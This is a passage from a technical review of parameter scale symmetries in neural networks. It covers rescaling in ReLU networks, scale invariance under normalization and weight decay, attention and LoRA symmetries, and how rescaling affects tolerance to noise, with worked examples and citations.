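|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.005 |

The neurons in the first three rows are rescalings of one another, so they compute the same function. The neuron in the last row is larger overall and computes a different function, but a network can start with pairs of such neurons whose outputs cancel. Gradient flow keeps $r^2-a^2$ fixed, so the neuron in the second row stays lazy until its contribution grows to around 100.

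Large outgoing weights can lead to rich learning in a ReLU network but not in a linear one. In a linear network, a neuron's large outgoing weight hardly changes, so the output is nearly a linear function of the incoming weights, and training amounts to ordinary linear regression. In a ReLU network, changing the direction of a neuron's incoming weights also changes which inputs activate it, so the features change. Exact solutions of small models agree with this. Daniel Kunin and others found in *Get Rich Quick* (2024) that linear networks learn features quickly only from balanced starts, whereas ReLU networks can learn them faster from unbalanced starts that speed up the earlier layers. In *From Lazy to Rich* (2025), Dominé and colleagues solved the training of linear networks with various relative layer scales and found solutions across the whole range from rich to lazy.

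### Rescaling a network in the middle of training

An extreme rescaling can make a network look much sharper without changing its function. This is the basis of a well-known objection to flatness as an explanation of generalization. Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*, tested what happens if training continues after such a rescaling. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons on 500 MNIST images to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. It classified all the training images correctly by epoch 140. At epoch 639 they multiplied one layer's weights and biases by 5.9, divided the next layer's weights by 5.9, and continued training with SGD.

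Zhang and colleagues measured sharpness as the largest rise in loss within a tiny box around the weights. It jumped at the rescaling and then quickly fell. The gradients were so large at first that the network briefly lost its perfect training accuracy, but SGD soon returned it to nearly the same function. With a factor of 5.0, the function did not change at all, and the sharpness still jumped and fell. In a third run, with a factor of 6.0 and 5,000 more epochs, the sharpness curve eventually looked like a continuation of the curve before the rescaling. Zhang and colleagues suggest that rescaling puts the network in an "unnatural" region of weight space.

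One explanation is that the network became balanced again, since the large steps right after the rescaling would push it toward balance. But the experiment tracked sharpness, not the size of each layer's weights, and sharpness can recover without any change in balance.

The cross-entropy loss of the one-neuron network on a single example at $x=1$ is $\log(1+e^{-z})$, where $z=aw$ is the output. Once $z$ is large, the sharpness is about $Se^{-z}$, with $S=a^2+w^2$. Under gradient flow, $z$ also grows at the rate $Se^{-z}$, so $e^z$ grows by about $S$ per unit of time if we treat $S$ as constant. After training for a time $t$, the sharpness is therefore about $S/(St)=1/t$, which does not depend on $S$.

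Now rescale a balanced neuron by 5.9 at time $t_0$. This multiplies $S$ by 17.4, and the sharpness jumps by the same factor. From then on it is about

$$\frac{1}{(t-t_0)+t_0/17.4}.$$

The sharpness halves within $0.06\,t_0$. Once training has run ten times as long after the rescaling as before it, the sharpness is within 10% of the value for an unrescaled neuron. Gradient flow conserved the imbalance throughout. The sharpness fell because the rescaled neuron became confident faster, and the curvature of cross-entropy shrinks as confidence grows. Measuring the squared sizes of the layers during the recovery would show how much of it came from rebalancing.

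Even so, the experiment shows that the sharpness added by rescaling doesn't last when training with cross-entropy continues. Training is unlikely to produce the most extreme rescalings, because a neuron with a very large imbalance needs a very small step size to stay stable. Moderate imbalances, such as those from layers of different widths, can persist through a whole run. The tests covered only one small network, with a single factor of up to 6 applied to a whole layer. They also don't apply to a network rescaled after training, because no further training steps follow that could reduce its sharpness.

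## Scale symmetries in normalization layers, attention and low-rank adapters

Transformers and other current architectures normalize the signal between layers, use attention, and mostly replace ReLU with smoother activations. The gradient rule $\nabla L(g\theta)=g^{-\top}\nabla L(\theta)$ still holds, because it applies to any linear change of the weights that preserves the function. But each component has its own set of such changes. Attention allows far more of them than a ReLU layer does, and smooth activations allow rescaling only approximately.

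### Weights that can be scaled alone

A normalization layer brings a layer's outputs to a standard size. Batch normalization treats each neuron separately. It takes the neuron's totals $z=w\cdot x$ over a batch of examples, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Multiplying $w$ by $c>0$ multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by $c$, so the result stays the same. A ReLU neuron needs smaller outgoing weights to compensate for larger incoming ones, but a neuron followed by batch normalization needs no compensation:

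$$L(cw)=L(w)\quad\text{for every } c>0.$$

Weights are scale-invariant if multiplying them by a positive factor leaves the network's output unchanged. Layer normalization, the usual kind of normalization in transformers, computes the mean and standard deviation over all neurons in a layer for a single input, so it cancels a factor only if the whole weight matrix is multiplied by it.

Differentiating the equation with respect to $w$ gives $\nabla L(cw)=\nabla L(w)/c$, so the gradient shrinks in proportion as the weights grow. Now write $w=ru$, where $r$ is the length of $w$ and $u$ its direction. A gradient step gives

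$$ru-\frac{\eta}{r}\nabla L(u)=r\left(u-\frac{\eta}{r^2}\nabla L(u)\right).$$

When a layer is normalized, only the direction of its weight vector $w$ affects the function, and gradient descent changes that direction at an effective learning rate of $\eta/\lVert w\rVert^2$. The factor $1/\lVert w\rVert^2$ is the same as the $1/d^2$ from ReLU rescaling. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (van Laarhoven, 2017) derives this rate and shows that Adam's effective rate is $\eta/\lVert w\rVert$.

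The loss $L(w)=1-w_1/\lVert w\rVert$ is scale-invariant and lowest when $w$ points along the first axis. At $w=(0,1)$ the gradient is $(-1,0)$, and a gradient descent step with learning rate 0.1 turns the weights by 5.7 degrees. At $(0,10)$, which computes the same function, a step with the same learning rate turns them by 0.057 degrees. Adam's first step with this learning rate turns them by 5.7 and 0.57 degrees, respectively.

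### Weight decay sets the learning speed

Differentiating $L(cw)=L(w)$ with respect to $c$ instead gives $w\cdot\nabla L(w)=0$, so the gradient is always perpendicular to the weights. By Pythagoras, each step of plain gradient descent makes them longer:

$$\lVert w_{t+1}\rVert^2=\lVert w_t\rVert^2+\eta^2\lVert\nabla L(w_t)\rVert^2.$$

Without weight decay, the effective learning rate keeps falling. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) measured a tenfold drop over the first 50 epochs of one training run, whereas with weight decay the rate stayed roughly constant between scheduled changes.

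In a network without normalization, weight decay can favour simpler functions by penalizing large weights. For scale-invariant weights it cannot, because a network can shrink its weights as far as it likes and still compute the same function. Weight decay instead controls how fast the direction changes. Let $G$ be the size of the gradient at unit length, so that the gradient at length $r$ is $G/r$. For small $\eta\lambda$, one step changes the squared length to about

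$$(1-2\eta\lambda)\,r^2+\frac{\eta^2G^2}{r^2}.$$

Gradient steps increase the weight norm $r$ and weight decay reduces it. The two effects cancel when $r^2=G\sqrt{\eta/(2\lambda)}$, where $G$ is the gradient norm at $r=1$, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the weight decay. The weights then turn by $\eta G/r^2=\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$ radians per step, regardless of the size of the gradient. With a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0005, that is 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees.

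Once the length of the weights has settled, weight decay and the learning rate affect the speed of learning only through their product. (Van Laarhoven writes the effective learning rate as $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$, but the paper's formula for the weight length gives $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$.) The paper's experiments support this. For a small convolutional network with batch normalization on CIFAR-10, the best learning rate for SGD was inversely proportional to the weight decay. When van Laarhoven reset the weights to length 1 after every update, weight decay had almost no effect, except at very large values.

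This mechanism also evens out learning across a network. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, derived the turning speed for AdamW, the version of Adam that applies weight decay directly to the weights:

$$\sqrt{2\eta\lambda\,\frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}},$$

where $\beta_1$ is the momentum setting. Gradient size drops out here too, so every scale-invariant neuron ends up turning at the same speed. If the weight decay goes into the gradient before Adam divides it, the speed does depend on gradient size. The paper's experiments suggest that this difference is part of the reason AdamW works better. For SGD, *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) finds that all normalized layers approach the same ratio of gradient size to weight size, which lets one learning rate suit them all.

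The product $\eta\lambda$ also matters when training large language models. A popular recipe, muP, divides Adam's learning rate by $m$ for a network $m$ times as wide, so that a rate tuned on a small model also suits a large one. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-style language models with up to a billion weights in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025). The best rate carried over well only when they also multiplied the weight decay by $m$, which keeps $\eta\lambda$ fixed and cancels muP's adjustment late in training. They conclude that muP mostly acts as a gradual learning-rate warm-up.

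These formulas describe averages, and the length need not settle at a fixed value. Amin, Chang and Khanna (2026), in *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?*, replace the approximation with an exact law for SGD. At constant $\eta$ and $\lambda$, with $\Phi=\eta/\big((1-\eta\lambda)\lVert w\rVert^2\big)$ as the effective step, it reads

$$\Phi_{t+1}=\frac{B\,\Phi_t}{1+\Phi_t^2G_t^2},\qquad B=\frac{1}{(1-\eta\lambda)^2}.$$

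Weight decay increases the step through $B$, and growth of the weights reduces it through the denominator. The two effects balance at $\Phi G=\sqrt{B-1}$, which is again 0.01 for the settings above. But this balance point is unstable in a regression model that the paper solves exactly, and small deviations spiral away from it. That model has no minibatch noise, whereas Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi assume that noise dominates each update, so both results can be right. Growth of the weights also slows Adam less than SGD, because the effective learning rate is inversely proportional to the weights' length for Adam and to the square of that length for SGD.

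Momentum makes scale-invariant weights grow faster. Each gradient is perpendicular to the weights at the step where it is computed, but the running sum of old gradients may not be perpendicular to the current weights. *MuonGS* (2026) removes the part of each update that lies along the weights, as the earlier optimizer AdamP does for weights it detects as scale-invariant.

Two training runs can compute the same function at every step and still have scale-invariant weights of very different lengths, so the length gives no information about the function. *Position* (2025), a critique of measures meant to predict generalization, proves that an exponentially growing learning rate with adjusted weight decay can reproduce the functions of ordinary training exactly, with much larger weights. For plain SGD, training the rescaled weights $\hat w_t=\alpha^tw_t$ requires the learning rate $\eta\,\alpha^{2t+1}$,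 and with $\alpha=1/(1-\eta\lambda)$ it requires no weight decay. At the settings above, the weights are about 148 times longer than in the ordinary run after 100,000 steps.

### How scale-invariant transformers are

Exact scale invariance requires normalization in the right places, which most transformers lack. In the common design, each block reads a normalized copy of a running sum, the residual stream, and adds its output to that sum. Doubling one block's output weights doubles its contribution to the sum, and later normalization cannot undo this. The network computes the same function only if every weight that writes to the stream, including the input embeddings, is scaled by the same factor.

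*An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) calls exact invariance a "strong idealisation" and lists biases, residual connections and the unnormalized last layer among the things that break it. In *HyperTransfer* (2026), making the weights of NanoGPT, a small language model, exactly invariant required adding normalization after every linear map in the attention and feed-forward blocks.

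A network can also combine scale-invariant layers with layers that are not scale-invariant. In a small network from *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026), weight decay shrank two scale-invariant layers much more than the output layer, which was not scale-invariant. The output layer's weights have to stay large enough to fit the data, but nothing in the loss stops the other two layers from shrinking. As they shrink, their effective learning rate rises, which the paper links to sudden spikes in the loss.

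### Attention

An attention layer lets each position in a sequence collect information from the others. Each head (one of several parallel copies) turns the vector $x$ at a position into a query $W_Qx$, a key $W_Kx$ and a value $W_Vx$. The dot product of one position's query with a second position's key determines how much of the second position's value the first receives. A matrix $W_O$ maps the collected values to the layer's output.

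Since queries and keys only meet in a dot product, any invertible matrix $M$ can act on one if its inverse transpose acts on the other:

$$(Mq)^\top(M^{-\top}k)=q^\top k.$$

Values pass through no activation before $W_O$, so replacing $(W_V,W_O)$ with $(NW_V,\,W_ON^{-1})$ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible $N$. The survey by Zhao and colleagues lists both this symmetry and the one for queries and keys. Each applies to every head separately and has $64^2=4{,}096$ dimensions for a head of width 64. GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 144 such heads, therefore has about 1.18 million dimensions of attention symmetry, roughly 1% of its 124 million weights.

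Only part of this symmetry affects gradient descent. Any invertible matrix is a stretch along perpendicular axes followed by a rotation or reflection. The rotation or reflection is orthogonal, so it leaves gradient descent unchanged. The stretch acts like ReLU rescaling, so it changes the effective learning rates of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ in opposite directions.

Adam treats each weight separately, so rotations affect it too. *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera, 2026) restricts its equivariance result for AdamW to signed permutations, which reorder coordinates and flip signs.

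Many recent language models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate pairs of query and key coordinates by angles proportional to the position in the sequence. The matrix $M$ must then commute with all these rotations. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) proves that this leaves only a rotation and a scaling for each pair, so the query–key freedom falls from 4,096 dimensions to 64. The value–output freedom is unchanged. The remaining query–key symmetries include 32 positive factors, each of which multiplies a pair of query coordinates and divides the matching pair of key coordinates, much like rescaling 32 ReLU neurons.

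| Change to a head of width 64 | Dimensions | Dimensions with RoPE | Gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating queries and keys together | 2,016 | 32 | Same training | Different |
| Stretching queries, shrinking keys | 2,080 | 32 | Different | Different |
| Rotating values, undoing it in $W_O$ | 2,016 | 2,016 | Same training | Different |
| Stretching values, shrinking $W_O$ | 2,080 | 2,080 | Different | Different |
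| Exchanging whole heads | 0 (discrete) | 0 (discrete) | Same training | Same training |

Grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values, reduces the freedom further because heads in a group must change together. According to *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026), the query–key freedom of a layer with both RoPE and grouping has dimension equal to the head width times the number of groups. For 32 heads of width 128 in 8 groups, that is 1,024 dimensions, compared with 524,288 without RoPE or grouping.

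Rotations that don't affect gradient descent can still affect other operations, such as rounding weights to fewer bits. *GaugeQuant* (2026) learns value–output rotations that reduce outliers before rounding. It doesn't rotate the query–key side, because the few rotations that RoPE allows there would do little to reduce outliers.

### Low-rank adapters

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a large model cheaply. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains a small correction, so the layer uses $W+sBA$, where $s$ is a fixed scale. For an $n\times m$ matrix $W$, $B$ is $n\times r$ and $A$ is $r\times m$, with a small rank $r$ such as 8. For any invertible $r\times r$ matrix $C$,

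$$(BC)(C^{-1}A)=BA,$$

so the two factors have the same freedom as values and outputs in attention.

Training usually starts with $B=0$ and $A$ random, so the model initially behaves as it did before fine-tuning. This start is as unbalanced as possible. The gradient with respect to $A$ has $B^\top$ as a factor, so only $B$ changes on the first step. Gradient flow conserves $AA^\top-B^\top B$, the matrix version of a ReLU neuron's imbalance, so the factors never become exactly balanced. As with ReLU networks, the imbalance matters less if the factors grow a lot.

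Castin, Nadjahi and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced LoRA*, show why balance helps in the final phase of training. Suppose the correction has to match a target matrix of rank $r$ under squared error. Near a minimum, the speed of gradient descent depends on the condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the Hessian:

$$\kappa=\frac{\sigma_1(A)^2+\sigma_1(B)^2}{\min\big(\sigma_r(A)^2,\,\sigma_r(B)^2\big)},$$

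where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_r$ are a factor's largest and smallest singular values (the amounts by which it stretches different directions). Balanced factors, with $AA^\top=B^\top B$, give the smallest possible $\kappa$. For a rank-one target of size 1, factors of length 1 and 1 have $\kappa=2$, while factors of length 10 and 0.1 have $\kappa=10{,}001$. With the best step size, the guaranteed drop in loss per step near the minimum is 89% for the first pair and 0.04% for the second.

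For an adapter in a deep network, the paper proves only that balanced factors minimize an upper bound on $\kappa$, and the proof assumes the network fits the data perfectly. The resulting method, BaLoRA, replaces the factors after every optimizer step with a balanced pair that has the same product.

The gains in practice are small. Castin and colleagues fine-tuned the feed-forward layers of Qwen-2.5-3B, a language model with about 3 billion weights, using AdamW. On five instruction datasets at rank 8, BaLoRA's test loss was at most 0.002 below LoRA's. On a billion tokens of mathematics problems the differences in final training loss were larger:

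| Rank | LoRA | LoRA-RITE | RefLoRA | BaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.035 | 1.047 | 1.027 | 1.026 |
| 16 | 1.032 | 1.045 | 1.023 | 1.020 |
| 32 | 1.031 | 1.046 | 1.024 | 1.017 |
| 64 | 1.030 | 1.052 | 1.027 | 1.015 |
| 128 | 1.030 | 1.069 | 1.032 | 1.014 |

LoRA-RITE uses an optimizer whose updates don't depend on how the low-rank product is split into factors, much as Path-SGD's updates are unaffected by rescaling. It did worse than plain LoRA at every rank, so removing this dependence is not enough to make training faster. The comparison may have put LoRA-RITE at a disadvantage, since all methods used learning rates taken from a different dataset.

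RefLoRA also balances the factors but performed worse than plain LoRA at rank 128. It begins with 100 steps of ordinary LoRA and picks a different balanced pair. When the factors have full rank, two balanced pairs with the same product differ only by an orthogonal matrix. Gradient descent would update the product identically for either pair, but AdamW does not, so the choice of pair may account for some of the gap.

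LoRA+, an earlier method, unbalances the factors instead. According to *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), it gives $B$ a learning rate 16 times that of $A$. Under Adam without weight decay, this is equivalent to ordinary LoRA with a 4 times higher learning rate and a less balanced start, in which the initial $A$ is 4 times larger. Unbalancing the factors can help early, when $B$ has to grow from zero, even if balancing them helps near the end. Consistent with this, BaLoRA started more slowly than LoRA in small synthetic tests and overtook it later.

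Some optimizers bring the factors close to balance without a correction. *PoLoRA* (2026) uses a step size of $\eta/(\lVert A\rVert_2+\lVert B\rVert_2)$, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is the largest singular value. For a given product, unbalanced factors would therefore take smaller steps. But when the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on mathematics, the ratio $\lVert B\rVert_2/\lVert A\rVert_2$ rose from 0 and settled near 1 at every rank they tried. The ratio compares only the largest singular values, so the others could still be out of balance.

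Attention symmetries also make adapters hard to compare between models, because separately pretrained models need not use the same internal coordinates. Kawamoto and colleagues prove that if each head's coordinates are in an independent random order with random signs, adapters for the same task on two models are nearly perpendicular. For 12 layers with 12 heads of width 64 and equal-sized updates in each head, the typical cosine is at most 0.0074. Symmetry alone doesn't guarantee this randomness, but the paper's tests on CLIP image models fit the prediction. A single adapter made by summing those of several models worked nearly as well on each model as that model's own adapter.

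### Smooth activations

GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, is $x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. Rescaling a GELU neuron by $c$ gives

$$\tfrac1c\,\mathrm{GELU}(cx)=x\,\Phi(cx),$$

which depends on $c$. At $x=1$, the one-neuron network $a\,\mathrm{GELU}(wx)$ outputs 0.84 for $(w,a)=(1,1)$, 1.00 for $(10,\,0.1)$ and 0.54 for $(0.1,\,10)$. Scaling the incoming weights up turns the neuron into a ReLU, and scaling them down turns it into the linear function $x/2$. Moderate rescalings of inputs far from zero change little, but an extreme rescaling produces a different function.

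In the PathCond test on GELU networks, rescaling changed the outputs by about 10% or less. Lebeurrier and colleagues measured this on random initial weights and limited the factors to between $e^{-5}$ and $e^{5}$ (about 0.007 and 148), because larger ones could cause numerical failures. The change shrank with depth, perhaps because the deeper networks had mostly equal-width layers, which PathCond barely rescales. Other rescalings can change the output far more, as with the neuron above.

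Many transformers now use gated activations such as SwiGLU, in which each hidden neuron multiplies a smooth activation by a second, linear term:

$$d_i\,\mathrm{SiLU}(u_i\cdot x)\,(v_i\cdot x),$$

where SiLU is another smooth relative of ReLU. Rescaling $u_i$ changes the function, as with GELU. But the second term is linear, so multiplying $v_i$ by any nonzero number and dividing $d_i$ by it preserves the function exactly. The ReLU results about gradients, learning rates and conserved imbalance therefore hold for $v_i$ and $d_i$ in these networks, while for $u_i$ they are only approximate.

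## How rescaling changes tolerance to noise

Rescaled copies of a network compute the same function, but noise of the same size on every weight or every hidden activation can damage one copy far more than another. Noise in the input harms all copies equally, and so does weight noise proportional to the size of each weight. Reordering neurons doesn't change the effect of any of these kinds of noise.

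### Four kinds of noise

A rescaling multiplies each weight $\theta_i$ by a positive factor $d_i$. To see how this changes tolerance to a given kind of noise, we can add the noise to the rescaled network and find the noise on the original network that would change the function in the same way.

Input noise is the simplest case. Rescaled copies agree on every input, and a noisy input is just another input.

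Proportional noise turns a weight $\theta_i$ into $\theta_i(1+\varepsilon_i)$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is a random number that doesn't depend on the weight's size. Rescaling multiplies the weight by $d_i$, so its noisy value becomes $d_i\theta_i(1+\varepsilon_i)$, which is $d_i$ times the original noisy weight. The two noisy networks are therefore rescaled copies of each other and give the same output for every draw of the noise. The same holds when connections are deleted at random, because deleting a weight means setting $\varepsilon_i=-1$.

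Noise of a fixed size works differently, because

$$d_i\theta_i+\varepsilon_i=d_i\left(\theta_i+\frac{\varepsilon_i}{d_i}\right).$$

If rescaling multiplies a weight by $d$, adding noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the rescaled weight changes the function as much as adding noise of standard deviation $\sigma/d$ to the original weight. For example, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 makes the function ten times less sensitive to noise on the incoming weights and ten times more sensitive to noise on the outgoing weights.

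The same argument applies to noise on hidden activations. Rescaling a neuron by $c$ multiplies its activation by $c$, so noise of a fixed size becomes $c$ times smaller relative to the activation. Larger incoming weights therefore always reduce the effect of this noise. Noise proportional to the activation, such as dropout, affects all rescaled copies of the network equally.

The one-neuron network $a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$ gives the sizes of these effects. Let $aw=1$, so that the network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and take $x=1$ with right answer 1 and half the squared error as the loss. If both weights receive independent noise $\xi_w$ and $\xi_a$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, the output error is

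$$(a+\xi_a)(w+\xi_w)-1=a\,\xi_w+w\,\xi_a+\xi_a\xi_w.$$

The three terms are uncorrelated, so the expected loss is

$$\frac{\sigma^2(a^2+w^2)+\sigma^4}{2}.$$

With $\sigma=0.1$, fixed-size weight noise gives an expected loss of 0.010 at $(w,a)=(1,1)$ and 0.500 at $(10,\,0.1)$, where the noise on the outgoing weight is as large as the weight itself. Under proportional noise, the expected loss is 0.010 at both points because the error, $(1+\varepsilon_a)(1+\varepsilon_w)-1$, doesn't depend on the weights.

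| Noise with standard deviation 0.1 | $(1,\,1)$ | $(10,\,0.1)$ | $(0.1,\,10)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the input | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| On each weight, proportional to its size | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| On each weight, fixed size | 0.010 | 0.500 | 0.379 |
| On the hidden activation, fixed size | 0.005 | 0.00005 | 0.500 |

The formula would also give 0.500 for fixed-size weight noise at $(0.1,\,10)$, but it ignores the ReLU. The incoming weight there is no larger than the noise, so the noise makes it negative in about 16% of draws. The neuron then outputs 0, which limits the error. The ReLU also biases the output, which averages 1.08 rather than 1 even though the noise averages to zero. *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?* (2026) gives a clearer example, in which the correct output is 0 because the last neuron is inactive, so noise can only increase the output.

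Noise proportional to weight size can still favour small weights when the network's function is allowed to change. Basalyga and Salinas, in *When Response Variability Increases Neural Network Robustness to Synaptic Noise*, modelled brain connections that fluctuate in proportion to their strength. They found that adding noise to the input neurons when choosing the weights made the network more robust to these fluctuations, because it led to smaller weights. In one example, the added noise reduced the squared error by about 20%. Their basic model has a single layer of weights, so smaller weights mean a different function. Rescaling brings no such gain, because it offsets smaller incoming weights with larger outgoing ones.

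### Which copy tolerates weight noise best

In the one-neuron network, the copy $(1,1)$ tolerates noise best because the network has a single output and an input of size 1. In a larger network, the most tolerant copy may have incoming and outgoing weights of different lengths.

Take a neuron in the last hidden layer, with input vector $x$, activation $h$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ outgoing weights $a$. To first order, fixed-size noise on its weights changes the squared output by $\sigma^2(A+B)$ on average, where

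$$A=\lVert a\rVert^2\;\mathbb E\big[\lVert x\rVert^2\,\mathbf 1_{\text{active}}\big],\qquad B=n_{\text{out}}\;\mathbb E[h^2].$$

The average is over the data, and $\mathbf 1_{\text{active}}$ is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 otherwise. $A$ comes from noise on the incoming weights, which the outgoing weights amplify, and $B$ comes from noise on the outgoing weights, which the activation amplifies. Rescaling the neuron by $c$ changes $A+B$ to $A/c^2+Bc^2$, which is smallest at $c=(A/B)^{1/4}$, where the two terms are equal.

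In the MNIST network with two hidden layers of 4,000 neurons, $A$ and $B$ can be equal even when a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have very different lengths. With the common random initialization described earlier, a neuron in the last hidden layer has a squared length of about 2 for its incoming weights and about 0.005 for its outgoing weights. Let $R$ be the average squared length of $x$. The neuron is active half the time, so $A=0.005\times R/2=0.0025R$. Its average squared activation is $R/4000$, so $B=10\times R/4000=0.0025R$.

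The two parts are equal, so this neuron already has the best scale for tolerating weight noise, although its incoming weights are 20 times as long as its outgoing ones. Rescaling the neuron to make the two lengths equal would multiply $A$ by 20 and divide $B$ by 20, making the damage about ten times as large. Equal lengths are worse here because noise affects 4,000 incoming weights but only 10 outgoing ones. Weight decay favours equal lengths, so it doesn't necessarily lead to the copy that is most robust to weight noise.

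For small noise, the expected rise in loss is $\sigma^2/2$ times the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries. Tolerance to weight noise is therefore one measure of flatness, which many researchers have used to predict generalization.

### Theorems for linear networks

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived the exact effect of noise on linear networks with two layers of weights, $\hat y=W_2W_1x$. In these networks, many more weight settings compute the same function than in ReLU networks. The theorems compare networks that reach the lowest possible squared error on the same $P$ training examples.

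If independent zero-mean noise with variance $\sigma_x^2$ enters the input, the expected loss is

$$\frac{\sigma_x^2}{2}\lVert W_2W_1\rVert_F^2+\text{constant},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Only the product $W_2W_1$ matters, and the product is the function. Input noise does favour some functions over others. Among those that fit the training data equally well, it favours the one with the smallest product matrix, which ignores input directions that never occur in the data. But it cannot distinguish between copies of the same function.

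For weight noise, Braun and colleagues let the noise on $W_1$ have variance inversely proportional to the total squared size of the training inputs, and the noise on $W_2$ have variance inversely proportional to the number of outputs. The expected loss is then

$$\frac{1}{2P}\Big(\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2+\text{constant}\Big),$$

where the columns of $X$ are the training inputs, so $W_1X$ holds the hidden activations. Weight noise favours networks with small hidden activations and small output weights. The assumption about variances only gives the two terms equal coefficients. For general variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, the noise adds

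$$\tfrac12\Big(\sigma_1^2\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2\,\mathbb E\lVert x\rVert^2+n_{\text{out}}\,\sigma_2^2\,\mathbb E\lVert W_1x\rVert^2+n_{\text{hid}}\,n_{\text{out}}\,\sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2\,\mathbb E\lVert x\rVert^2\Big),$$

where $n_{\text{hid}}$ is the number of hidden neurons. With one neuron, $x=1$ and equal variances, this is the one-neuron formula. Changing the ratio of the variances only multiplies the best hidden activations by a common factor.

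All the networks that minimize the expected loss under weight noise also have the same hidden activations, up to a rotation or reflection, so the similarity between the hidden activations for any two inputs is the same in every such network. Networks that are robust only to input noise can have nearly arbitrary hidden activations. Braun and colleagues suggest that pressure to tolerate weight noise could help explain why different networks, and brains, develop similar internal representations.

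A third theorem covers both kinds of noise at once, but only for whitened inputs, which have equal variance in every direction. In that case, the most tolerant networks are those with the smallest total squared weight. For other inputs, the most tolerant network depends on the input statistics in a more complicated way.

### A test on MNIST

The theorems don't apply to ReLU networks, so Braun and colleagues tested those by experiment. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons on MNIST from 8 random starts, with small initial weights. They then made four altered versions of each trained network:

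- a rescaled version, with every neuron's incoming weights multiplied by a constant and its outgoing weights divided by it
- a padded version, with extra neurons that had random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights
- a duplicated version, with copies of the neurons and correspondingly smaller outgoing weights
- a version with changes to the incoming weights along input directions that never occur in the training images.

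The first three compute exactly the same function as the original. The fourth matches it on the training images but can differ elsewhere.

Without noise, none of the alterations raised the test error. With noise added to the inputs, only the fourth version did worse than the original, because the noise reached input directions that the training images never use. With noise added to the weights, the fourth version did as well as the original. The rescaled, padded and duplicated versions lost accuracy faster than the original, each at a different rate, and the duplicated version lost it most slowly of the three.

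The one-neuron network shows why the rates differ. Each version in the next table computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and the noise on every weight has standard deviation 0.1.

| Version | Neurons $(w,a)$ | Sum of squared weights | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $(1,1)$ | 2 | 0.010 |
| Duplicated | $(1,0.5)$, $(1,0.5)$ | 2.5 | 0.013 |
| Padded | $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ | 3 | 0.015 |
| Rescaled by 10 | $(10,0.1)$ | 100.01 | 0.500 |
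| Duplicated, then rescaled by 0.71 | $(0.71,0.71)$, $(0.71,0.71)$ | 2 | 0.010 |

The padding neuron affects the output only when noise makes its outgoing weight nonzero. Duplication halves the damage from noise on the incoming weights, because the noise on the two copies partly averages out, but doubles the damage from noise on the outgoing weights. The rescaled version becomes arbitrarily fragile as the scaling factor grows, so its place in the MNIST ranking depends on the factor chosen.

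The last row shows that the duplicated network is fragile only because its neurons have the wrong scale. Rescaling both neurons by 0.71 restores the original tolerance almost exactly. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Under a condition on the network, the smallest total squared weight among networks that compute the same function is the same at every sufficient width. This minimum equals twice the sum of the sizes of the neurons' contributions, after combining neurons that switch on or off at the same boundary. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ it is 2. The paper doesn't study noise, but in this example total squared weight determines nearly all of the damage from noise.

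### Balancing recurrent networks

In a feedforward network, no scale of hidden activations is best for tolerating noise on them, because larger activations always drown out more of it. In a recurrent network, neurons feed back into one another, so increasing one neuron's activity requires larger weights into it and smaller weights out of it to preserve the network's function. *Synaptic balancing* (Stock, Harvey and colleagues, 2022) showed that a best scale usually exists in recurrent networks and that neurons can find it using local information.

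Their networks follow

$$\tau\dot x=-x+J\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+W_{\text{in}}u,\qquad y=W_{\text{out}}x,$$

where $x$ is the activity of the neurons, $u$ the input, $y$ the output, $\tau$ a time constant, and $J_{ij}$ the weight from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$. Multiplying neuron $i$'s activity by $c_i$ changes $J_{ij}$ to $J_{ij}c_i/c_j$, with matching changes to the input and output weights. The network then produces the same output over time for every input.

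Stock and colleagues define sensitivity as the average squared change in $\tau\dot x$ that a small random disturbance of the activity causes, relative to the size of the disturbance. For a ReLU network it is

$$S=\sum_{i,j}p_j\,J_{ij}^2\left(\frac{c_i}{c_j}\right)^2+\text{constant},$$

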